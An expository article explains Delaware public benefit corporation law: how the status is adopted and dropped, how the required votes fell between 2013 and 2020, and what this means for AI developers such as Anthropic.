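# Public benefit corporation status in Delaware: how it is adopted, dropped and enforced, and what that means for AI developers

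## What a public benefit corporation is under Delaware law

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit Delaware company whose founding document names a benefit to people other than its stockholders, and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside profit. Delaware's legislature created the form in 2013. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the best-known developers of artificial intelligence, are PBCs. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public, at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion. Anthropic's directors are allowed, and on paper required, to consider more than the return to those buyers.

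How much that matters depends mostly on ordinary corporate law, because a PBC is an ordinary corporation with a few extra rules.

### How a Delaware corporation works

Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. The charter sets the company's purpose, classes of stock and voting rules, and it overrides the company's internal rules, called bylaws. The Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) governs every company incorporated in Delaware, including those with offices elsewhere, such as Anthropic in San Francisco.

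Under section 141(a) of the DGCL, the board of directors runs the business, not the stockholders. The board appoints and supervises the chief executive and the other officers. Stockholders vote on fairly few matters. They elect the directors and vote on most mergers and most changes to the charter. The board normally has to approve a merger or charter change first, and the stockholders then accept or reject it by whatever majority the statute or the charter requires.

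Votes attach to shares, and a charter can give some shares more votes than others. Meta's public shares carry one vote each, and its insiders' shares carry ten. Laster (2024) noted in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case about Meta's directors, that Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes with only 13.6% of the equity. Lawyers call a holder in that position a controlling stockholder. Several holders who agree to act together can also count as one.

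A controlling group can rewrite a charter within days. In 2008 Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster together held more than 70% of craigslist, the classified-advertising site, and two of its three board seats. According to the opinion in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), published by the Delaware Courts, they signed one consent as directors and another as majority stockholders on 1 January, restated the whole charter on 2 January, and told eBay, the other large stockholder, what they had done on 3 January.

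Fiduciary duties limit how directors and controlling stockholders can use their power. Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide. Controlling stockholders also owe duties to minority stockholders.

Judges are reluctant to second-guess business decisions, though. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were well informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and it upholds a decision it can attribute to "any rational business purpose". A plaintiff can defeat the presumption with evidence that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, lacked the relevant facts or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision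 was entirely fair, which is a much harder standard to meet.

Laster, a judge on the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, distinguishes the standard of conduct from the standard of review. The standard of conduct is how directors should act under the law, and the standard of review is the test a judge applies afterwards. Directors can fall short of the standard of conduct and still pass the standard of review.

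### Stockholder value as the default

The standard of conduct for an ordinary corporation is to promote its value for its stockholders. The best-known modern statement of this standard comes from the craigslist dispute.

eBay had bought 28.4% of craigslist in August 2004 and later started a competing service. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three measures. They staggered the directors' terms, so that eBay could no longer be sure of electing anyone. They issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%. And they adopted a rights plan, or poison pill, which would let holders buy new shares at $0.00005 each if, among other triggers, an outsider acquired 15% of the company. The threat of that dilution makes a large purchase ruinous for the buyer. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a law firm's summary, gives the result: the court upheld the staggered terms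 and rescinded the other two measures.

Newmark and Buckmaster argued that the poison pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. The judge accepted that they sincerely did not want craigslist to be about maximizing stockholders' wealth, and even admired them for it. But they had chosen a for-profit form and taken eBay's money. In the opinion from the Delaware Courts, the judge wrote that the "Inc." after such a company's name has to mean at least that its directors must promote its value for its stockholders.

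The ruling is narrower than that line may suggest. The judge also found that Newmark and Buckmaster had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing, and he applied a tougher test than the business judgment rule because boards can use poison pills to entrench themselves. Under the same opinion, directors have wide discretion over everyday decisions and may give to charity, pay higher wages or cultivate a particular culture, as long as they can rationally claim that stockholders will eventually gain. Newmark and Buckmaster openly disclaimed that aim, and eBay, as an outside investor, had a reason to object. The judge remarked that if they had been the only stockholders affected, nobody would have been there to complain.

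A board may consider the interests of other groups if stockholders get some related benefit, but not during an auction of the company. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (Moore, 1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale is inevitable, the board's task changes from preserving the company to getting the most for its stockholders. Revlon's board had made a deal with one bidder that effectively ended the auction, partly out of concern for people who held the company's notes. The court treated this as a breach of loyalty because the noteholders already had whatever protection their contracts gave them, and the extra protection came at the stockholders' expense.

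When a company is sold, its board must take reasonable steps to obtain the best price available, according to a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022, updated June 2026). The guide describes this as the board's existing fiduciary duties applied to a sale. In *The Geography of Revlon-Land*, Bainbridge quotes the *Revlon* court's statement that directors change from "defenders of the corporate bastion" to "auctioneers", and argues that the metaphor hid serious doctrinal problems.

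Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to ABC News what a public benefit charter is meant to avoid. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, he said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because the price was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

A third case tested whether "stockholder value" could cover harm to the rest of society. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that sensible investors spread their money across the whole market, so over time their returns follow the whole economy. On this view, directors owe duties to stockholders as diversified investors, and breach them when they raise one company's profits by damaging the wider economy. The complaint drew on press reports that Meta had pursued user engagement despite internal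 research linking Instagram to mental health problems among teenagers.

Economists call such costs negative externalities, meaning effects on outsiders that the company causing them does not pay for, such as a factory's pollution. Laster dismissed the suit on 30 April 2024. A company's directors owe their duties to its stockholders as holders of its stock, whatever else those stockholders own, and Laster thought this so basic that earlier Delaware decisions had never needed to spell it out. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) calls the outcome unsurprising but raises concerns about the opinion's broad phrasing. Although a board has no duty to reduce externalities, it may still choose to do so in some cases.

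An AI developer with an ordinary charter therefore has no fiduciary duty to consider harm its systems might do to outsiders, except where that harm would hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost business. But Laster also noted that the DGCL lets a company tailor its directors' duties through its charter, so people who want a board to serve some wider interest can write that in. The PBC form is a ready-made way to do this.

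### The definition in the statute

Sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), the subchapter titled *Public Benefit Corporations*, contain the rules for PBCs. Under section 361, the rest of the DGCL also applies to a PBC, except where the subchapter adds to or changes it. So the board still manages the company, the stockholders still elect the board, and a controlling stockholder keeps its control.

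Section 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation "intended to produce a public benefit or public benefits" and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Unlike an ordinary charter, a PBC's charter must state in its heading that the company is a public benefit corporation, and its purpose clause must identify at least one specific public benefit that the company will promote (its benefit purpose). The company may also include "public benefit corporation" or "PBC" in its name. If it doesn't, it must tell people who receive newly issued shares that it is a PBC, unless the shares are issued in a registered public offering or the company already has registered securities.

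Delaware law defines a public benefit very broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of people, entities, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The Delaware Code lists eleven kinds of effect, including artistic, medical, religious and technological ones, but only as examples. It sets no minimum size for the benefit, and no official has to approve it.

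Section 365(a) contains the balancing duty, the main thing that separates a PBC from any other corporation. The board must manage the company in a way that balances:

- the stockholders' pecuniary interests, meaning their financial return;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit in the charter.

A PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The second group includes employees, customers, neighbors and anyone else the company materially affects, even if the benefit purpose has nothing to do with them. The statute does not rank or weight the three interests, so a board could favor stockholders in one decision and the public benefit in the next and still be balancing. It also has no separate rule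 for selling the company, so any freedom directors have to turn down the highest bid comes from the same balancing duty.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its share sale, gives the company's benefit purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared copies of the charter that another researcher had obtained from the state, and reports that in the 2021 version, Anthropic promised to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions up to 2024 have the "long term benefit" wording, which AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* locates in Article III. Both versions leave "responsibly" undefined and set no measure of success. This is lawful because section 362 requires only that the benefit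 be specific, but it leaves the board to decide, in the first instance, what the purpose demands.

People describe the form as both a permission and an obligation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, says that it "allows" the board to pursue the mission and the interests of affected people along with stockholders' returns. Anthropic's registration statement uses "required to balance", which is closer to the statute's "shall". Both descriptions are accurate. The permission gives directors a defense if a stockholder accuses them of giving up profit, which is roughly the defense that Newmark and Buckmaster lacked. The obligation matters only if someone can enforce it against the directors.

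### B Corps, nonprofits and other states' benefit corporations

PBC status is a legal form, whereas a "B Corp" is a company certified by B Lab, a private nonprofit that assesses businesses against its own social and environmental standards. If B Lab withdraws the certificate, the company's charter and its directors' duties stay the same. A company can have both the certificate and PBC status, and B Lab often makes a change of legal form a condition of certification, which is probably why people mix up the two. Delaware does not require a PBC to have any outside certificate, but section 366(c) of the Delaware Code allows a company's charter or bylaws to require one, or to require the company to use a third party's standard.

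A nonprofit differs more deeply, because it has no owners. It can earn a surplus but cannot pay it out to the people who control it, and a state attorney general can go to court if they misuse its assets. A PBC has stockholders and can pay them dividends, and sections 361 to 368 give an attorney general no role in policing its benefit purpose. Willison points out that a PBC also does not have to file the annual public documents that a nonprofit files with the tax authorities. Section 363 bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC, but a nonprofit may own stock in one, an arrangement that OpenAI has. Confusingly, California calls an ordinary charitable nonprofit a "nonprofit public benefit corporation".

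Most other states with a benefit corporation law based it on a model act that B Lab promoted, with local variations. The model act requires a company to pursue a *general* public benefit, defined as a material positive impact on society and the environment taken as a whole. The company must also assess itself against a third-party standard and publish a report every year. Delaware instead requires a *specific* benefit of the company's choosing. A Delaware PBC must report only every two years and only to its stockholders, and its board chooses the standards for measuring progress. A general description of "benefit corporations" may therefore attribute disclosure duties to a Delaware PBC that it does not have.

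Anthropic's benefit purpose names humanity as the beneficiary, but people who own no stock cannot vote at its stockholder meetings, and under section 365(b) the directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. For people without stock, the value of PBC status therefore depends on who does have the power to remove the benefit purpose from the charter, and who can sue over how the directors balance it against other interests while it remains there.

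## How a company adopts a benefit purpose, and how the required vote fell

A company can start out as a PBC or become one later. Founders who want to start as one file a charter that identifies the company as a PBC in its heading and states a benefit purpose. They need nobody else's consent, because nobody else owns stock yet.

A company that has not yet received any payment for its stock can also amend its charter however it likes under section 241 of the DGCL (Delaware Code, *Amendment of certificate of incorporation before receipt of payment for stock*, 2012). A majority of the directors can approve the change or, if the company has no directors yet, a majority of the incorporators, the people who set the company up.

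Once a company has received payment for stock, it must follow section 242 of the Delaware Code to amend its charter. The board passes a resolution proposing the amendment, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must approve it. Some amendments also need a separate vote by a class or series of stock that they affect. Stockholders cannot start this process themselves, so a charter cannot change against the board's will, according to a textbook on Open Casebook.

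"Outstanding" stock means all the stock investors currently hold, whether or not they vote it. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. Delaware uses an easier test for a few technical changes. Under section 242(d), as amended by the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 353* (2026), a company listed on a stock exchange can change its number of authorized shares if the votes for the change outnumber the votes against. This test doesn't apply to changes to the purpose clause, so adding a benefit purpose still requires a majority of all outstanding stock.

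Removing a benefit purpose now takes the same vote as adding one. From 2013 to 2020, section 363 of the DGCL required special votes for both steps. The legislature relaxed those requirements in 2015 and abolished them in 2020.

### The 2013 rule

The original section 363 was part of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, which created the PBC and took effect on 1 August 2013. To become a PBC, an ordinary corporation needed the approval of 90% of the outstanding shares of each class of its stock, including nonvoting stock. A PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of each class, again including nonvoting stock, to stop being a PBC or to reword its benefit purpose. The section applied these votes to mergers as well as charter amendments, so that a company could not avoid them by merging into a company of the other type.

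Because each class was counted separately, anyone with more than 10% of a single class could stop a company from becoming a PBC, even if that class was a tiny part of the company and otherwise had no vote. Anyone with more than a third of a class could stop a PBC from dropping its status. Founders with ten votes per share got no advantage from the extra votes, because the section counted shares within each class.

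The 2013 act also gave appraisal rights to stockholders of a company that became a PBC. A stockholder who had not voted for the change could ask the Court of Chancery to set the fair value of the shares, and the company then had to pay that amount in cash. In mergers, Delaware generally denies appraisal to holders of listed shares, who can sell on the exchange. The act did not apply that limit to companies becoming PBCs, so even a large listed company would have had to buy out its dissenters. Stockholders of a PBC that dropped its status by amending its charter got no appraisal rights.

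The act therefore made it harder for an ordinary company to adopt a benefit purpose than for a benefit corporation to drop one. According to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger in *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020), people saw the hurdles as important protections for stockholders, largely because directors of the two kinds of company have different duties.

The enacted text required a 90% vote to adopt benefit status and a two-thirds vote to drop it. Williams (2015), in *Amendments to the DGCL*, and Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) wrongly give 90% as the original requirement for dropping it as well. The legislature left the exit vote at two-thirds in 2015, though a reader relying on these accounts would conclude that it was cut from 90%.

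### The 2015 and 2020 amendments

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 75* (2015) cut the vote required to become a public benefit corporation from 90% to two-thirds. Both adopting and dropping the status now required two-thirds of the outstanding stock entitled to vote, as the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows. Holders of nonvoting stock no longer had a vote, and the voting classes were counted together. Dropping the status became easier in that respect, because a third of one small class could no longer block it.

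The 2015 amendments also ended the special appraisal right for most stockholders whose shares were listed on an exchange or had more than 2,000 holders of record. These stockholders kept the right if a merger would force them to accept something other than similarly tradable shares. Stockholders in private companies kept the right in full.

For private companies, the 2015 changes may have made the appraisal problem worse. Take a private company worth $300 million with one class of stock. Under the 2013 rule, a conversion needed 90% approval, so holders of at most 10% of the stock could demand payment, or about $30 million. After 2015, a conversion needed only two-thirds approval, so holders of up to a third could demand payment. If they all did and the court agreed with the $300 million valuation, the company would owe $100 million.

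The legislature dealt with this in House Bill 341. Micheletti's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) reports that the Delaware State Bar Association had proposed the amendments. Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020), a page on a legislation-tracking site, records a vote of 40 to 1 in the House on 18 June and 21 to 0 in the Senate on 23 June. The governor signed the bill on 16 July 2020. The lopsided votes are weak evidence of what legislators thought of PBCs, because the bill had 24 sections and also covered emergency powers during the COVID-19 pandemic, electronic signatures and filing fees.

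Section 17 of the act, reproduced in the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, removed both two-thirds vote requirements and the special appraisal right from section 363, so the ordinary rules for charter amendments and mergers applied instead.

| Version of section 363 | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being a PBC | Special appraisal right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class, voting or nonvoting | Two-thirds of each class, voting or nonvoting | On entry, in private and listed companies |
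| 2015 | Two-thirds of outstanding stock entitled to vote | Two-thirds of outstanding stock entitled to vote | On entry, mainly in private companies |
| 2020 | Majority of outstanding stock entitled to vote (section 242) | Majority of outstanding stock entitled to vote (section 242) | None |

The general appraisal statute, section 262, still applies to mergers. Richards, Layton & Finger expected it to give stockholders appraisal rights in many mergers involving PBCs. A private company that wants to avoid paying cash to stockholders who seek appraisal therefore has a reason to convert by amending its charter rather than through a merger.

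Section 363 is still in the Delaware Code, but it is now a single sentence about nonprofit nonstock corporations, which are nonprofits with members instead of stockholders. It bars them from merging with a PBC and from any merger in which the surviving company's charter gains a benefit purpose. Guides that cite section 363 as requiring a two-thirds vote are out of date.

### What the votes mean in practice

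Suppose a company has 100 million shares of one class, each with one vote. Stockholders vote 70 million of them, and the holders of the other 30 million never return a ballot.

- Under a majority rule, the proposal needs 50,000,001 votes, or about 71% of the votes cast. It can survive almost 20 million votes against.
- Under a two-thirds rule, it needs 66,666,667 votes, or about 95% of the votes cast. A little over 3.3 million votes against will defeat it.
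- Under a 90% rule, it needs 90 million votes. It fails even if every stockholder who votes is in favor.

The 2013 entry rule was thus close to a ban for a listed company with many small stockholders, since low turnout alone could defeat the proposal. The later two-thirds rule was still very demanding. Even today's majority rule is stricter than it sounds. In a company with 100 million shares and 70% turnout, more than seven in ten of the votes cast must be in favor. The lighter test for changing the number of authorized shares would require only a little over 35 million votes.

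The same arithmetic applies to a vote to drop the benefit purpose. If this company had been a PBC between 2015 and 2020, holders of about 3.3% of its stock could have blocked the change by voting no, because the 30 million shares that were not voted would have had the same effect as no votes. Under the present rule, opponents would need 20% of the stock.

Turnout matters much less in a company with a few large owners. The craigslist litigation predates Delaware's PBCs, but the company's ownership shows how each of the three versions of the rule would have treated a dissenting investor. eBay held 28.4%, and Newmark and Buckmaster together held more than 70%. If they had all owned a single class of stock, eBay could have blocked a conversion under the 2013 rule. Under the 2015 rule, it would have lost the vote but could have demanded cash for its shares because craigslist was private. Under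 the rule in force since 2020, its vote could not have blocked the conversion, and it would not have had the special appraisal right.

Shares with extra votes also matter more now. Under the DGCL, a majority of the stock means a majority of the votes when some shares carry more votes than others. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so if the board proposed adopting or removing a benefit purpose, he could provide the required stockholder approval alone. Under the 2013 rule, holders of 90% of Meta's public class would have had to agree to adopt a benefit purpose, and holders of two-thirds to remove it.

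### Why Delaware lowered the vote

The best-documented reason is the cost of appraisal. According to Richards, Layton & Finger, appraisal rights severely restricted conversions by private companies, because few would risk having to pay dissenters in cash. The law firm Goodwin also says that the prospect of these payments often deterred companies, in *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status*. A young company may be worth a great deal on paper but have little cash beyond what it needs to operate, so paying even a modest number of dissenters could be a serious problem.

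Potter Anderson attributes the 2015 reduction partly to doubts that companies could ever obtain the supermajority then required. According to Goodwin, some companies also avoided PBC status because they feared that the two-thirds requirement would put off investors who wanted to be free to sell later. A venture capital fund, for example, usually makes its return when a company is sold or goes public. If the best offer comes from an ordinary corporation that will pay in its own shares, a two-thirds requirement lets a minority of stockholders block the deal.

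Richards, Layton & Finger also argues more generally that the DGCL is a flexible statute meant to let companies choose the governance that suits them. On this view, the legislature should set a modest default and let companies add stricter rules.

It is less clear how much the old rules kept companies from converting. In July 2020 the law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that it knew of no listed Delaware corporation that had converted since 2015, even though listed companies had been able to convert without triggering appraisal for those five years. Appraisal therefore cannot explain the lack of conversions, but the two-thirds vote might, especially given the turnout figures above. Veeva, a listed software company, converted within a year of the repeal. However, one early conversion is weak evidence, and perhaps most listed companies did not want the status.

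A startup that incorporates as a PBC has never needed a stockholder vote or faced the special appraisal right on entry. Yet Wilson Sonsini reported that the vast majority of startups were still choosing the ordinary form, although investors had become more comfortable with PBCs. This suggests that lack of demand was a large part of the reason more companies didn't become PBCs. It doesn't rule out Goodwin's explanation, however, since a startup that began as a PBC still needed a two-thirds vote to give up that status.

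The law firms mostly presented the 2020 amendments as a way to help companies become PBCs, but the amendments also lowered the vote required to stop being one from two-thirds to a majority. The appraisal argument doesn't support the lower exit vote, because the special appraisal right applied only on entry. The legislature could have repealed that right and lowered the entry vote to a majority while leaving the exit vote at two-thirds.

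Goodwin's point about investors supports the lower exit vote. But the minority veto that worries a venture fund also makes a benefit purpose credible to an employee who takes a lower salary for it or an investor who buys stock because of it. If a bare majority can remove the purpose, they can rely on it only as long as that majority continues to support it. The choice of exit vote therefore depends partly on whether Delaware should want as many PBCs as possible or fewer PBCs with firmer commitments.

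Supporters of the change can reply that a company that wants a firmer commitment can restore the old two-thirds vote in its charter, or set a higher one. Section 102(b)(4), which appears in the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020), allows a charter to require a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action. Potter Anderson and Richards, Layton & Finger both note that the ordinary majority applies only if the charter does not require more.

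Writing a two-thirds vote into the charter works well for founders who care about the purpose and can bargain from a strong position, but less well for everyone else. Before 2020, the law required at least a two-thirds vote, and investors could not negotiate it away. Now someone has to ask for it, often while trying to raise money from people who would prefer not to have it. People who own no stock take no part in that negotiation. They also have to read a company's charter to learn whether it has this protection, because the letters "PBC" don't indicate it.

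### Companies that were already PBCs

House Bill 341's repeal of the two-thirds votes applied to existing PBCs as well as new ones. Under sections 22 to 24 of the bill, the repeal took effect as soon as the governor signed it. The only transitional rule in the repeal of section 363 preserved stockholders' appraisal rights in mergers that the company had agreed to before the signing. According to Wilson Sonsini, there were thousands of Delaware PBCs by then.

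An investor who bought 35% of the voting stock of a Delaware public benefit corporation in 2016 could block the removal of its benefit purpose, because removal required a two-thirds vote. The investor lost that veto on 16 July 2020, when the statutory requirement fell to a majority, unless the company's charter contained its own two-thirds requirement. The bill had been introduced only 41 days earlier, and adding a charter requirement in time would have required a board resolution and a stockholder vote. A company could still add one afterwards, but only with the approval of the holders of a majority of its stock.

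Section 394 of the DGCL allows the legislature to do this by reserving its power to amend or repeal the statute at any time. The section also makes the DGCL and its later amendments part of every Delaware corporation's charter, except where a provision does not fit that corporation's purposes. Anyone who buys stock in a Delaware company is therefore subject to rules that the state has reserved the right to change.

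States began reserving this power because of *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which the US Supreme Court held that the college's charter was a contract and that the Constitution prevented New Hampshire from rewriting it. Justice Joseph Story added in a separate opinion that a state could change a charter later if it reserved the right to do so when granting it. Delaware reserves that right in Section 394.

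The power to amend does not extend to taking away a remedy against a corporation or its officers for a liability they have already incurred. If a PBC had dropped its status in 2018 with only 55% of the vote, for instance, the 2020 repeal would not have removed an existing claim over that breach. An amendment can still change the voting rule for a company's future decisions.

Delaware's constitution requires two-thirds of the members elected to each house to approve any change to the general corporation law, according to a bill summary from the Delaware General Assembly (2026). This makes the statute harder to amend than most laws, though only one legislator voted against the 2020 bill. A future legislature could restore the two-thirds exit vote or loosen the rules further, and either change could apply to existing companies.

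A supermajority requirement in a company's own charter is more secure than one in the statute, because it remains in force if the statutory requirement is repealed. A charter that relied on section 363 without setting its own vote lost the two-thirds requirement in 2020. Anthropic's first charter dates from 2021, so the statutory requirement never applied to it, and any requirement above a majority has to come from its charter.

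## The ways a company can drop its benefit purpose

Since 2020 Delaware has had no special procedure for leaving PBC status. A company can drop its benefit purpose through the same procedures any corporation uses to change its charter, merge, move to another state or sell its business. The default rules are in three subchapters of the Delaware Code: *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, and *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. The table covers companies whose charters add no further protection. "Majority" means a majority of all outstanding stock entitled to vote.

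| Step | Who must approve | Appraisal for a dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the benefit purpose | Board and majority | No |
| Reword or widen the purpose | Board and majority | No |
| Merge into an ordinary company | Board and, usually, majority | Usually in a private company; in a listed one, mainly when the buyer pays cash |
| Convert to a corporation of another state | Board and majority | Usually in a private company; generally not in a listed one |
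| Sell substantially all of the business | Board and majority | No |
| Move the business to a wholly owned subsidiary | Board alone | No |

### The board has to act first

As with any charter amendment, the board must propose deleting a benefit purpose and declare the change advisable before stockholders can vote on it. A merger, a conversion or a sale of the whole business also needs the board's approval. If the directors refuse, even holders of 99% of the votes cannot delete the purpose. The board's resolution may also allow it to abandon an amendment that stockholders have already approved, until the filing takes effect.

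Whoever controls the board can therefore block the company from dropping its benefit purpose, but only while that control lasts. Under section 141(k) of the DGCL, holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors without cause. A majority holder can replace a reluctant board and have the new directors propose the amendment. Staggered terms slow this down, because stockholders normally need cause to remove a director before the term ends. If a charter lets one class of stock elect most of the directors, that class holds the veto, however small its financial stake.

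Bidders, parent companies and stockholders can sometimes act without the sitting board's approval. A bidder can buy shares directly from stockholders until it has the votes to replace the directors, although a poison pill may make this too expensive. Section 253 lets a parent that owns at least 90% of each voting class of a subsidiary's stock merge with it without the approval of the subsidiary's board. Section 275(c) lets stockholders dissolve a company without action by its directors if every holder entitled to vote consents in writing. A dissolved PBC pays its debts and distributes what remains to its stockholders, with nothing set aside for the public benefit.

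The board's control over proposals also limits stockholders who want to protect the purpose. They cannot add a supermajority voting requirement to the charter unless the directors propose it.

### Deleting the purpose from the charter

A charter amendment that drops PBC status must remove both the benefit purpose and the statement in the charter's heading that the company is a PBC. The board first declares the amendment advisable, then puts it to a vote at an annual or special meeting. If a majority approves, the company files a certificate with Delaware's Secretary of State and becomes an ordinary corporation when the filing takes effect.

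A company that only removes "PBC" from its name is still a PBC, and its directors still have a balancing duty. Section 242(d) allows the board to change the name without a stockholder vote, unless the charter requires one.

A private company can usually drop its benefit purpose without holding a stockholder meeting. Under section 228 of the DGCL, stockholders with enough votes to pass a proposal can sign a written consent instead, unless the charter forbids it. The company must then notify the stockholders who did not sign, as JD Supra's *Delaware Implements Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* mentions in its summary of the 2023 amendments. A minority investor could therefore learn of the change only after the company has filed it, as eBay did with craigslist's new charter.

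A stockholder who opposes the change keeps the same shares, now in an ordinary company, and has no right to be paid cash for them unless the charter grants appraisal rights for charter amendments, as section 262(c) permits. An investor in a listed company can sell on the exchange, but one in a private company may have no buyer or may have signed an agreement that restricts sales.

Section 242(b)(2) requires a class of stock to vote separately on a charter amendment that would adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights." The Delaware Supreme Court interpreted those words narrowly in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (2024). In 2022 Fox and Snap each amended their charters to protect officers from damages for breaching the duty of care. Fox's voting class and the holders of Snap's ten-vote shares approved the amendments, but neither company held a separate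 vote of its nonvoting Class A stockholders.

Class A holders sued, arguing that they were entitled to a class vote because they had lost the power to sue officers for damages. The trial judge thought their reading of "powers" had considerable merit, but followed older decisions that supported the opposite result. In one of them, *Dickey Clay* (1942), an amendment let the company issue more of a senior class of stock, which would be paid before the common stock. Holders of most of the common stock voted against it, but the court required no class vote, because the amendment worsened the common stock's position without changing any special quality of the shares.

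In the Fox and Snap cases, the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed that a class votes separately on a charter amendment only if the amendment harms a power, preference or special right that the charter gives to that class, including those the DGCL supplies by default. The right to sue an officer for carelessness comes with owning stock of any class, so an amendment limiting that right did not require a separate class vote.

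No court has applied this test to the deletion of a benefit purpose, but the deletion probably would not trigger a class vote, because the purpose applies to the whole company and stockholders of any class can sue to enforce the balancing requirement if they own enough shares. If so, a company that had sold only nonvoting stock to the public could drop its purpose without a vote of its public investors. The 2013 version of section 363 would have given those investors a vote. The result would be different if the charter gave one class its own power to veto changes to the purpose, since removing that power would harm that class in particular.

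### Keeping the status but loosening the purpose

A company can also stay a PBC and change its benefit purpose. Section 242(a)(2) allows an amendment to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" a company's purposes. Such an amendment requires the same vote as a deletion and carries no appraisal rights.

Suppose an AI developer's charter names preventing catastrophic accidents as its public benefit, and the board proposes to replace this with "broad access to advanced AI". A director who wanted to delay a risky product could cite the original wording, but the new wording would better support a director who wanted to release it. The company would still call itself a PBC, and outsiders might not notice the change.

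A PBC must always name at least one specific public benefit, so it cannot remove the clause entirely. But the Delaware Code does not define "specific", and it allows a charter to list several benefits without ranking them. Adding four benefits to the original one could weaken it almost as much as rewording it, because directors would have more benefits to cite in support of whatever they wanted to do.

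Before 2020, the two-thirds vote also protected charter clauses that required public reports or the use of an outside standard, according to Potter Anderson. A majority vote can now remove those clauses. If the company put the requirement in its bylaws instead, the directors may be able to repeal it alone, since many charters let boards amend bylaws.

The board can also loosen the company's commitments without an amendment. It sets its own objectives and standards, so it can replace a demanding target with an easy one at any meeting, and stockholders may not hear about it until the next biennial statement. The benefit purpose still legally binds the directors, but that may not reassure an employee who joined because of the original target.

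It can be hard to tell whether a new wording is weaker. Anthropic's later reference to humanity's long-term benefit is broader in some ways than its 2021 wording, but it also gives directors a clearer reason to put distant risks ahead of next year's revenue.

### Merging with an ordinary company

In a merger, each company's board must approve an agreement and declare it advisable. The PBC must notify all its stockholders, including those without votes, at least 20 days before the stockholder meeting. A majority must then approve the deal.

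A merger can remove the benefit purpose in two ways. The PBC may cease to exist as a separate company, leaving its business under the buyer's ordinary charter. Or it may survive as the buyer's subsidiary, with its charter rewritten in full by the merger agreement, as section 251 allows. The vote on the merger then also covers the new charter.

A buyer might leave the purpose in the subsidiary's charter to reassure employees or customers. But as the only stockholder, the buyer could choose the subsidiary's directors and have them delete the purpose at any time. Only the buyer could sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, so in practice nobody would enforce it.

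Section 251(h) allows some mergers without a stockholder meeting. If the target is listed or has more than 2,000 holders of record, the buyer can sign a merger agreement with the target's board and offer to buy shares directly from its stockholders, who decide whether to sell instead of voting on the merger. Once the buyer has as many shares as a merger vote would have required, it can complete the merger. Section 251(f) also removes the vote for a surviving company that issues only a limited number of new shares, but such a merger cannot change the company's charter, so it cannot remove a benefit purpose.

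Dissenters have more protection in a merger than in a charter amendment, because in most private companies they can ask for appraisal. If the merger is voted on at a meeting, they qualify only if they keep their shares until the merger takes effect, do not vote for it, and send the company a written demand before the vote. Voting against the merger does not count as a demand.

The rules differ for companies that are listed or have more than 2,000 holders of record. Their stockholders generally get appraisal rights if they have to take cash, but not if they receive shares of the surviving company or of another listed company. A stockholder in a listed PBC could therefore end up with shares in an ordinary listed company and no right to be bought out. A successful appraisal gets the stockholder a payment for the shares, but it leaves the merger in place and doesn't help the people the benefit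 purpose was meant to serve.

### Moving to another state

Section 266 lets a Delaware corporation convert into a corporation of another state, or into another kind of business such as a limited liability company (LLC). The board must approve the conversion and recommend it to stockholders, who must receive at least 20 days' notice and approve it by a majority.

This was much harder before 2022, when the statute required every stockholder to agree and the holder of a single share could block a conversion. Greenberg Traurig's *Preparation of Corporate and M&A Documents for Proposed 2022 Delaware Corporate Law* (2022) explains that the amendment brought the vote into line with the one for mergers. The change took effect on 1 August 2022 (Morris Nichols, 2022). Even under the old rule, a company could get much the same result by merging with a shell company that it had set up in the other state.

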